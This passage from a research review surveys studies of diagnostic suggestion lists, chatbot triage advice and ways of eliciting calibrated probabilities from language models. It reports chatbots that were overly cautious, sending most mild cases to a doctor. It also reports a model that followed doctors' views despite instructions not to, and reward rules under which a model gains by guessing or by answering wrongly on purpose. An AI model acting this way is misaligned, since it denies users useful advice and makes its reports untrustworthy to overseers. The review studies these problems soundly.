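The list can't be blamed for all these errors. Doctors without it missed the right diagnosis about 27% of the time in the same eight cases, so the 15.9% miss rate among doctors with the list is an improvement. A doctor who never saw the list can also write a wrong diagnosis that happens to be on it.

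The same team measured how often this happens in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021). The list contained 70.2% of the diagnoses written by doctors who saw it and 55.1% of those written by doctors who didn't. When the list missed the right answer, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw it were still on it, only about 15 points more than among doctors who hadn't seen it. The list therefore probably changed about one diagnosis in seven. It had the smallest effect on doctors' first choices (10 points) and the largest on their third (19 points), where a doctor would be more likely to put a rare disease. Because doctors could write only three diagnoses, the study couldn't show whether a list of ten would lead them to consider more.

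*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested a longer list on 90 medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, and could order any of 30 tests for each. Some students had an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes, which included the right one for three of the six patients. These students knew the right cause might not be on the list.

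| | No list | List with the answer | List without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 75% | 43% |
| Tests ordered per patient | 24.1 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Time per patient | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 52 s | 4 min 20 s |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 73 | 68 |

The drop from 49% to 43% could easily be due to chance, but the rise in confidence is less likely to be. Students also became more confident when the list didn't contain the correct diagnosis, which is worrying.

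This bare, alphabetical list didn't lead students to order more tests. They wrote down only three or four diagnoses per patient, so they weren't pursuing all 17. But students without the list already ordered four fifths of the available tests, which cost them nothing, so there was little room for an increase. The margin of error also allows for an increase of up to about three tests per patient.

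### Advice from language models

Early results with language models were disappointing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors on up to six challenging written cases in late 2023. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers excluded exceedingly rare diseases from the cases.

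Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI*, tried to improve how doctors and the model work together. They gave the same cases to 70 doctors and instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess each case separately from the doctor. The model then wrote a synthesis that showed where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the model's assessment first and 82% if they saw it after giving their own, compared with 75% for conventional resources alone. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the doctors who saw the model's assessment second, so part of their improvement may come from looking at each case twice.

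To broaden the doctors' thinking, the researchers had the model suggest five diagnoses and seven next steps, although the doctors had to submit only three of each. After doctors saw the model's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But these scores can't show excess testing, because doctors neither gained nor lost points for an unnecessary test, and a doctor who wanted to order all seven suggestions could still write down only three.

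The doctors' opinions also influenced the model, even though it had instructions to ignore what they had written. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the model went first. Finding a diagnosis on the model's list is therefore not independent confirmation if the doctor has already mentioned it to the model.

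In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first without help, then after seeing ten diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. Doctors who weren't blood specialists improved after seeing the list, and their scores no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. The specialists didn't improve significantly, and seeing the reasoning added no significant benefit for either group.

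When the list missed the disease, the odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse were 46 times as high as when the list included it. The estimate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to almost 5,900). Yu and colleagues counted an answer as improved only if it included the right diagnosis, and they grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, so the odds ratio doesn't measure harm. It would have been high even if doctors had ignored every list that missed the disease. The result does show that doctors rarely thought of a rare disease on a second look if the list had missed it. Every patient had a rare disease, so this study, like the one by McDuff and colleagues, doesn't show how such lists affect doctors' answers when the patient has a common one.

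The format of a model's advice could matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had no help, and others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | Change in accuracy compared with no help | How often radiologists repeated a wrong first choice |
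|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | +12.2 points | 30% |

Showing four alternatives may have made people more likely to accept the first item because weak alternatives make the leading one look stronger, an effect that Windschitl and Chambers found. But the model made mistakes on different patients in each format, and some mistakes may have been harder to spot than others. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists with the list did about as well as those with the reasoning (96% and 94%). The study is therefore weak evidence against lists.

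To find out how often a wrong suggestion misleads doctors, researchers need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. An assistant listened to each conversation and updated a list of diagnoses, which the doctor could see in only some consultations. The doctors' own three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the list and 62.3% without it.

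When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the list and 38.8% if they couldn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is close to the 15 points in the Japanese study. One of the three authors is from the company that makes the assistant. The doctors couldn't order scans or laboratory tests, so the experiment couldn't measure excess testing.

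### Emergency patients in Switzerland

The best evidence about tests comes from DDX-BRO, a trial in four Swiss emergency departments. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, report results for 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Each department alternated between usual care and periods in which doctors used Isabel Pro, a program that suggests diagnoses from the symptoms a doctor enters but isn't a language model. Junior doctors were supposed to consult its list right after examining the patient and before deciding on further tests, when it had the best chance of affecting those decisions.

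The main outcome was any sign that the diagnosis might have been poor. Patients met this definition if, within 14 days, they died, needed unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis, or if they were admitted and unexpectedly went to intensive care within 24 hours. This happened to 18% of patients in each group.

| | Usual care | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 96% | 95% |
| Urine test | 66% | 62% |
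| Sputum test | 19% | 25% |
| CT scan | 38% | 40% |
| MRI scan | 3% | 4% |
| Ultrasound | 48% | 46% |
| X-ray | 13% | 12% |
| Median time in the emergency department | 4.7 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Median hospital stay, if admitted | 4 days | 3 days |
| Median emergency department cost | 908 francs | 884 francs |
| Median total hospital cost | 1,139 francs | 1,206 francs |

None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment. The confidence intervals rule out increases of more than about 7% in emergency department costs and 3% in total hospital costs. The estimate for CT scans is less precise. The list could have raised the odds of a scan by as much as 26%, or five or six more patients scanned in every hundred. That is still much less than the 88% increase in odds from naming four serious conditions in the 1995 brain scan experiment.

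The trial could have missed some excess testing, because it recorded whether a patient had a blood test but not what the blood was tested for. Almost everyone had one, so adding a test for a rare disease to the same sample wouldn't have changed the share of patients tested. It would have increased costs, but only slightly if the test was cheap and few patients had it. Hautz and colleagues left the analysis of tests ordered after the emergency visit to a later paper.

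One result favoured usual care. Within seven days, 10% of patients in the list group had sought unscheduled care, compared with 7% in the usual-care group, a statistically significant difference. By 14 days the figures were 12% and 11%, so patients in the list group seem to have returned sooner but not much more often. The seven-day difference could also be due to chance, since it was one of about 15 secondary comparisons.

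The list may have had so little effect because doctors didn't end up with more diagnoses. In both groups, nearly 80% of patients left the emergency department with no recorded alternative to the main diagnosis, and only 2% had three or more. Junior doctors discussed every patient with a senior colleague, who may have removed far-fetched suggestions or already supplied the useful ones. Hautz and colleagues also point out that a written case contains all the relevant information, while doctors in an emergency department have to collect it themselves while being interrupted. A list based on incomplete findings can easily miss the right diagnosis.

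### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the language model GPT-4o in routine care at 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who are clinicians with a three-year diploma. For about half of the officers, the model read their notes during each consultation, advised on diagnosis and treatment, and showed a green, yellow or red signal for how serious any problem was.

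Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the GPT-4o group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds were 23% lower with GPT-4o, but the difference could be due to chance. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the GPT-4o group's notes higher. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient, so the advice didn't make officers prescribe more of everything. The researchers didn't report how many tests the officers ordered.

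Many of the same researchers had studied an earlier version of the system, which gave written feedback on possible diagnoses, tests and treatment. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and judged that 94% of the system's responses offered new diagnostic insights. Officers did not change their notes in 62% of the consultations.

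The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses, and officers adopted it fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. The reviewers objected to inappropriate medicines in 54 responses and the omission of a critical diagnosis in 37, but to inappropriate tests in only 3, compared with 46 of the officers' own initial notes. In these clinics, the model's advice was more often potentially harmful because it left out a dangerous disease than because it suggested the wrong test. But the reviewers were looking for harm and might not have objected to a cheap, unnecessary blood test.

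### Rare items and excess testing

Nobody knows whether rare items on a machine-made list lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. Of the list experiments described here, only those by Kämmer and Hautz and their colleagues counted tests, and both compared a list with no list. A common cause on a list might prevent one scan while a rare one prompts another, leaving the total unchanged. The 1995 experiment varied which conditions doctors-to-be read about, but those conditions were reasonable worries for that patient.

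The missing experiment would randomly give doctors one of four versions of the same list:

| | Names only | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Common causes and "something else" | Version A | Version B |
| The same causes plus ten rare ones | Version C | Version D |

If doctors ordered more tests with version C than with version A, the rare items would be responsible. If the difference between D and B was smaller than the difference between C and A, stating the probabilities would have prevented some of the extra testing. Doctors should also record which disease each test is meant to find, so that extra tests can be traced to rare items. Asking doctors to estimate probabilities would help explain the results but might change which tests they order, so the researchers should ask only some of them.

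An experiment with real patients would have to be very large. If the rare items raised the share of patients who get a CT scan from 38% to 41%, an 80% chance of detecting the increase would require about 8,300 patients across versions A and C. Testing whether probabilities remove the whole increase would require about 33,000 patients across all four versions, 27 times as many as in DDX-BRO. The actual numbers would be higher because patients who see the same doctor tend to get similar care.

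Starting with simulated patients would be cheaper. The researchers could record every test and give doctors a limited budget, so that they couldn't order everything for free as they could in Berlin. Some of the patients should have one of the rare diseases, or the experiment would measure only the drawbacks of listing them. But if each of the ten rare diseases has a probability of 0.01%, only one real patient in a thousand has any of them. If half the simulated patients had one, the benefit of listing the diseases would look 500 times too large, unless the researchers weighted the results by how common such patients really are.

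## What patients do with lists of possible causes

Patients read lists of possible causes without a doctor's training or a senior colleague to consult. Much of the research on how patients use these lists comes from web search, where people often assume that results are ordered by likelihood, and sometimes go from looking up a symptom to looking up a serious disease. The one experiment on order found that it made only a small difference to how serious people thought a symptom was. Chatbots can also advise people on whether to see a doctor. In tests, they told many people with minor complaints to see one, and ChatGPT Health underrated some emergencies.

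### Brain tumours in search results

White and Horvitz, in *Cyberchondria*, a 2009 Microsoft study, measured how often web pages about a symptom mention its different causes. They compared a sample of 40 million web pages with the top ten results from a general search engine and from a medical one. For each symptom, they counted mentions of two harmless causes and one serious one. The table shows the serious cause's share of those mentions.

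| Symptom and serious cause | Sample of the web | General search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

Each year, about 1 in 10,000 Americans develops a brain tumour and about 1 in 55,000 develops ALS. These rates are for the whole population, but Zielinska describes the tumour rate as the rate among people with a headache, which is the source of the 0.01% in the earlier weighted list. The true figure for a headache could be higher, because tumours cause headaches, or lower, because one person can have dozens of harmless headaches a year. White and Horvitz say only that it is much smaller than 3%.

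These percentages measure how often pages mentioned a cause, not how likely it is, and a page that called brain tumours a rare cause of headache would still have counted. But a reader who took the general search results at face value would think a tumour about half as likely as tension (26% against 48%). The search results were much more alarming than the web as a whole, so people writing about diseases out of proportion to the number of patients can't be the only reason. White and Horvitz suspect that clicks are part of the reason. Search engines promote pages that people click on, so if worried people click on pages about tumours, those pages rise in the results.

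The medical search engine left out tumours and ALS. This brought its results closest to the true frequencies of those conditions, but it would break the emergency physicians' rule of listing every potentially life-threatening cause.

### From a symptom to a serious disease

White and Horvitz also studied 11 months of search logs from 8,732 people who had looked up at least one of 12 common symptoms. They defined an "escalation" as a move within one session from a symptom, such as "headache", to a serious disease, such as "brain tumour", or to a more severe version of the symptom. Their software found escalations in 5.3% of 11,158 sessions and moves to a harmless explanation, such as caffeine withdrawal, in 7.4%.

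White and Horvitz checked 250 of the remaining sessions by hand, found that the software had missed many cases, and raised their estimates to about 33% for escalations and 25% for harmless explanations. But these figures include people who typed the disease before the symptom, or in the same query, and who may have been worried about it from the start. Without those people, the estimates are roughly 20% and 17%, too close to tell apart with a sample of 250. People therefore seem to have moved towards serious diseases about as often as towards harmless explanations, although the harmless ones are far more common.

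The logs can't show whether someone who searched for "brain tumour" was frightened or just curious, so White and Horvitz also surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who looked up health information online. Of these, 38% said doing so had made them more anxious at some point. Within that group, 64% blamed the mention of serious explanations, and 36% blamed pages that mentioned serious explanations with few or no harmless ones.

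The survey also asked about visits to the doctor. About 24% of respondents said that something online had persuaded them to make an appointment they probably wouldn't have made otherwise. Of these 122 people, 73% said the doctor had reassured them that their worries weren't justified. White and Horvitz conclude that only one in four had a condition that warranted the visit. That sounds like a lot of wasted appointments, but a one-in-four chance of a real problem is usually a good reason to see a doctor. (Some of the remaining 27% may also have had nothing wrong with them and simply not felt reassured.)

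Only 10.3% of the employees invited to take the survey completed it, and people who remembered a scare may have been more eager to respond. Zielinska adds that employees may not have been frank with their employer, and that nobody compared their answers with their searches.

### Reading order as likelihood

The employees also said how often they treated the order of search results as a sign of how likely each illness was. Of them, 23.5% did so always or often, 54% occasionally or rarely, and 22% never. Search engines don't rank pages by the probability of the diseases they describe, so this habit will mislead people whenever an alarming page comes first.

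Order within a page may matter too. *Predicting Escalations of Medical Queries Based on Web Page Structure and Content* (White and Horvitz, 2010) examined what people searched for after visiting pages that mentioned both serious and harmless causes. Searches escalated after 68.6% of the pages that put the serious cause first, and after 33.4% of those that put the harmless one first. The study deliberately used equal numbers of searches that escalated and searches that didn't, so these percentages aren't everyday rates. That selection doesn't distort the odds ratio, which is about 4.4. If 5% of people escalated after reading a page with the harmless cause first, that odds ratio would mean about 19% did so after a page with the serious cause first.

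People choose which health pages to read, so a difference between readers of pages that list causes in different orders may not be caused by the order. Philipp and White (2014), in *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines*, studied the logs of 190,000 people who had searched for headache information. Among people who typed the same query and saw the same results, those who clicked on more alarming pages had searched for 19% more serious conditions in the previous 30 days. Some readers of pages that list brain tumours first were probably already worried about them.

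An experiment can separate the two explanations. Lauckner and Hsieh (2013), in *The Presentation of Health-Related Search Results*, asked 274 students to imagine having four symptoms and gave them a page of ten mock search results for each symptom. Either three or seven results mentioned a serious illness, and these were either at the top or the bottom. The linked pages had the same content wherever the links appeared, and every page about brain tumours said the tumours were rare.

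Students rated a symptom as more serious when the alarming results came first (4.00 on a seven-point scale, against 3.66). They also thought they were slightly more likely to have the illness when seven results mentioned it instead of three (3.32 against 3.17). Both differences were statistically significant but small. Lauckner and Hsieh write that placement accounted for 12% of the variation in perceived seriousness, but all the factors in their statistical model together explain only 2% of it. The students weren't very frightened (3.16 out of 7 on average), though people with real symptoms might react more strongly.

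The number of alarming results affected ratings mainly among students who often looked up health information. Those with less experience gave about the same rating whether three or seven results mentioned the illness. A single mention may have been enough to worry them. If so, cutting a list from seven rare diseases to three would do little to reassure such readers.

Philipp and White also found signs that alarming results influence people less than earlier studies implied. For a short time, people who saw more alarming results may even have been less likely to look for medical care. The researchers inferred this from later searches for things like clinics, and they warn that it is very hard to use logs to separate the effect of the results from the characteristics of the people who saw them. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that frightening people will get them to see a doctor.

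### Chatbots' advice on when to see a doctor

A chatbot can name possible causes and recommend a next step in the same answer, whereas someone who reads a list of search results still has to decide what to do. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the recommendations of OpenAI's consumer health service. They wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency in each of the 960 responses. The table shows the results for the half of the cases that had a single correct answer.

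| Correct advice | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% |

The model did worst at the two extremes of urgency. It overestimated the urgency of 65% of the mildest cases, usually by one level, but recommended the emergency department for none of them. It classified 52% of the emergency patients as able to wait a day or two.

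The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, accounted for the rest. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the model sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across both sets, it missed 17% of emergencies. The true rate among users depends on how many of their emergencies are as easy to recognise as a stroke.

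The figure for mild cases probably understates the problem for people at home. The model was too cautious in 34% of responses when a case included test results or examination findings, but in 95% when it included only symptoms and medical history, which is all most users can provide.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) also found excessive caution. The Berlin group gave 22 OpenAI models 45 real cases that people had described online, ten times each. The mix of cases reflected what people ask about, with 2 emergencies, 30 that needed a doctor less urgently and 13 that needed no doctor.

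The best model was right 74% of the time, only seven percentage points more than a model that told everyone to see a doctor soon would have scored. On the 13 cases that needed no doctor, about 90% of the answers were wrong. Newer models weren't consistently better, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning recommended medical care in 99% of those cases. Such advice is safe for the individual, but Kopka and colleagues point out that it doesn't help anyone decide whether to see a doctor.

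GPT-5's advice also varied when researchers repeated the same cases. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, it gave both right and wrong advice on 42% of them. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether the advice they got is right.

OpenAI has released newer models since both studies, so the exact rates may be out of date. Both studies also forced the model to choose one level of urgency, whereas in an ordinary conversation it could ask questions or explain which changes should prompt a trip to hospital.

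### Too cautious and not cautious enough

ChatGPT Health overestimated how urgently some people needed care and missed some emergencies because it gave too many people an answer from the middle of the scale. Excessive caution alone should rarely cause a model to miss an emergency. One case described a 24-year-old man who had had a sore throat for three days and could eat and drink. When the cases included only symptoms and history, the model told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. It gave the same advice in 15 of 16 responses to a 36-year-old man with asthma who was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times.

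The AI model's explanations suggest how this happened. It advised the man with the sore throat to get checked because he might have strep, a bacterial throat infection, but not when the case included a negative strep test. It described the other man's asthma attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now". A possible infection was enough for it to send the first patient to a doctor, but it apparently needed clear evidence of danger to send the second to hospital. This is the opposite of the threshold model, in which a patient should need less evidence before acting when a delay could do more harm.

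Every model in the Berlin study except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies every time, and GPT-5 did so in 35 of 40 attempts. This doesn't contradict the errors over asthma in the other study, because two cases are far too few to show that a model is safe.

The mix of cases determines which error is more common. Suppose 1,000 people with the same mix of cases as in the Berlin study ask ChatGPT Health for advice, and it makes errors at the same rates as when it was given only symptoms and history.

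| | People | Error rate | People given the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 44 | 47% | 21 |
| Could stay at home | 289 | 95% | 275 |

If we count the textbook emergencies too, the model would miss about 7 emergencies instead of 21. Either way, most people who got the wrong advice would have made an unnecessary appointment, while a few could have died. So the complaints that chatbots alarm people and that they falsely reassure them can both be right.

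### Following the advice

Real users may get worse results than these tests suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled research in which members of the public reported too few of their symptoms and misapplied the advice they got, even when it was correct. In borderline cases, adding a remark that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3% to 13%. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

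People say they follow this kind of advice. El-Osta, Riboli-Sasco and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, surveyed 634 adults in early 2024 about symptom checkers, which are programs that ask about symptoms and suggest causes or a next step. Most respondents had used the one run by the National Health Service. Among those who had received a recommendation, about four in five said the checker had told them to consult a health professional, and 88% said they followed its recommendations always or most of the time. If people treat chatbots the same way, many unnecessary recommendations to see a health professional will lead to appointments.

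### Reassurance and worry

In the same survey, 69% agreed that using a symptom checker was reassuring and made them less anxious about their health. This is evidence against the idea that looking up symptoms mostly frightens people. Many of these people had presumably been told to see a professional, so a clear next step may be reassuring even when people aren't told that nothing is wrong.

The survey wasn't a random sample, though, and it asked about symptom checkers, not chatbots. People who found the checkers reassuring were much more likely to use them, so some of those who had been frightened may have stopped. The result is also compatible with the Microsoft survey, because someone who usually feels reassured can still remember one search that scared them. Feeling reassured isn't always good either, since the man with asthma might have been glad to hear that he could wait.

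An average can also hide a minority who react badly. Zielinska describes research by Muse and colleagues in which 74% of people with high health anxiety looked up health information at least once a month, compared with 17% of those with low health anxiety. She also describes a study by Baumgartner and Hartmann in which people with more health anxiety were more likely to feel frightened, overwhelmed and confused after searching, but no more or less likely to feel reassured. The people who react worst to lists of possible causes may therefore read them most often.

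Individual stories can show how bad this gets, but not how often it happens. Zielinska quotes a 2001 article about a 30-year-old woman with tingling and numbness in her legs. After months of searching the web and reading other people's accounts in a neurological chat room, she became convinced that she had multiple sclerosis and was dying. Accounts of people whose health worries grew while they talked to a chatbot have the same limitation, even when they come from therapists. Kopka and colleagues suggest that constant advice to see a doctor could increase anxiety and reassurance-seeking in vulnerable users, but they didn't measure this.

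People with health anxiety often seek reassurance repeatedly, and a chatbot will answer the same question as many times as they ask it. If one answer in five is alarming, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one alarming answer. Kopka and colleagues found that asking ten times and acting on the most urgent answer would lower accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points. Acting on the least urgent answer would raise it by 4 points, but the researchers warn patients against this because it could lead them to ignore a real emergency.

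## Getting probabilities from a model

Researchers can get the numbers for a weighted list by reading the model's internal probabilities for the next word, counting how often it gives each answer when they repeat a question, asking it to write a probability for one answer, or asking it to divide 100% among all the answers. These methods often produce different numbers for the same model and question. Dividing 100% among the answers has worked best in direct comparisons, but they didn't check the figures for rare items.

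### Internal next-word probabilities

The name of a disease usually takes several tokens, and the probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer names therefore tend to have lower probabilities. A disease with two names, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", has a separate probability for each.

In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues tried to correct for length. They gave a small model 392 published cases, each followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and measured how well it predicted 11,698 diagnoses that other models had suggested. Their measure, perplexity, is an average per token. A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones.

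The median perplexity was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for wrong ones. But a randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 67% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The method also didn't reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the best wrong one on the same list.

One patient's case shows why these numbers can't serve as probabilities of disease. The correct diagnosis, "immune checkpoint inhibitor-associated pneumonitis", had a perplexity of 19.0, and the wrong diagnosis, "infection", had a perplexity of 30.7. If "infection" is a single token, its probability was 1/30.7, or about 3%. If the longer name has eight tokens, its probability was 1/19⁸, or about 1 in 17 billion. Averaging per token puts the two diagnoses in the right order, but the result is no longer a probability.

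### Counting repeated answers

If someone asks a model the same question many times, the share of answers that name a disease can differ from the probability the model would give that disease. Suppose a model would put migraine at 60% and tension headache at 40%. If someone asks it 100 times for the most likely cause, the right answer is migraine every time, so migraine would make up 100% of the answers. A model that names a disease in 30% of its answers hasn't given that disease a probability of 30%. It may be switching between several diseases that it would rate about equally, or reacting to small random differences in its reasoning.

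Telling a model to answer at random in the right proportions doesn't make its answers follow those proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 attempts. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

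The same model correctly described the first distribution as 70% and 30%, but it could have copied those figures from the instructions. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, and separately asked it to estimate the distribution of the public's answers. Matching the real surveys would have required changing 46% of the simulated answers, compared with 22% of the estimated distribution.

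Training models to follow instructions seems to make them worse at this kind of sampling. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers have published every stage of training, the error grew at each stage after the initial training on text, from 0.24 to 0.44. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, can't fix this, because some questions would need a temperature of about 17 and GPT-4o's maximum is 2.

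Other comparisons also show that the two methods measure different things. On nine tasks about human behaviour in *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they wrote out a distribution than when researchers built one from repeated answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found large differences between the two methods when models chose among 300 airports, and notes that estimating the least likely choices by repetition would take thousands of requests. Rare diseases would need even more, since even a model that sampled perfectly would have to answer about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of naming a one-in-ten-thousand disease at least once.

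### One stated probability

A verbalised probability is one that the model writes in its answer, for example in reply to "How likely is it for the patient to have sepsis?" *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compared verbalised probabilities with internal ones, using the records of 660 patients at a large American hospital. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%.

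The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text for two openly available models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. They got probabilities by comparing the model's internal probabilities of answering "yes" and "no", by asking it for a percentage, and by training a conventional classifier on its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model). For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier directly on the patients' data. The table shows the expected calibration error for Llama, where 0 is best.

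| Method | Sepsis | Irregular heartbeat | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal "yes" or "no" | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Classifier using the model's embeddings | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Classifier using the patients' data | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The internal probabilities were always between 32.3% and 33.7%, whoever the patient was. They look good for sepsis only because that range happens to be fairly close to the 43% of patients who had it. The range is far from the 11% who had heart failure. On average, neither the internal nor the stated probabilities distinguished sick patients from healthy ones any better than chance.

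The stated percentages were also unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, Llama's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. A patient's sex can't be that informative, so the small change in wording probably changed the number the model usually gave. A model that said 11% for everyone would also have had an error close to zero.

These results are a reason for caution about the methods, but weaker evidence about current models. Both models are old, and they were given no symptoms or medical history. The classifiers had been trained on patients from the same hospital, so they had learned its base rates, which the models were not given. When GPT-4 was given full case descriptions, its stated probabilities were often closer to the truth than clinicians' were. The embeddings result is more encouraging because it means the model's internal numbers contained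 useful information missing from its answers.

A number between 0 and 1 may not be meant as a probability. *MedClarify* (2026), a system that asks patients follow-up questions, instructs the model to score a disease from 0.6 to 0.9 if it is "a possible diagnosis". The model lists five diseases, so if all five were possible, their scores would add up to between 300% and 450%.

### A distribution over all the answers

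In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models list every plausible answer with a probability, add "None of the above" where the list might be incomplete, and make the probabilities sum to 100%. They compared this with asking for one answer and its probability, and with asking for two answers and a probability for each. The table shows calibration errors for open questions, a mix of trivia and clinical cases.

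| What the model writes | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.630 | 0.277 |
| Two answers | 0.570 | 0.186 |
| Full distribution | 0.331 | 0.100 |
| Full distribution without "None of the above" | 0.501 | 0.126 |

The full distribution reduced the error by almost half for the small model and by nearly two thirds for GPT-4.1, and the accuracy of their answers hardly changed. The small model lost most of this benefit without "None of the above", because it couldn't list all the alternatives and had to divide the probability of the missing answers among the ones it had listed.

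Writing a distribution doesn't always help. It lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% on olympiad mathematics and science problems, which seldom have a natural second answer. The clinical cases exclude any that GPT-5 couldn't solve, which probably removed many of the patients for whom "None of the above" mattered most. For rare diseases, the main limitation is that Wang and colleagues scored only the probability of the top answer, so a model could have given every rare disease a probability of 3% without affecting the results much.

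*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a clinical agent that chooses tests and, after each result, gives a probability for every disease it is considering and for "none present". Across 546 hospital admissions, the agent ranked the true disease first 71% of the time based on the patient's history alone and 93% of the time after the tests. The average probability it gave rose from 68% to 91%, roughly in line with its accuracy.

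### Training for honest numbers

Models often learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which they try many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and its confidence q, and the reward is

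reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

To see why this favours true probabilities, suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The model earns 1 − (q − 1)² with probability p and −q² otherwise, and the average simplifies to

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so any other stated confidence lowers the average reward. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if the stated confidence is 30%, and −0.27 if it is 90%. When the confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

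Not every scoring rule has both properties. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. The model would therefore do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

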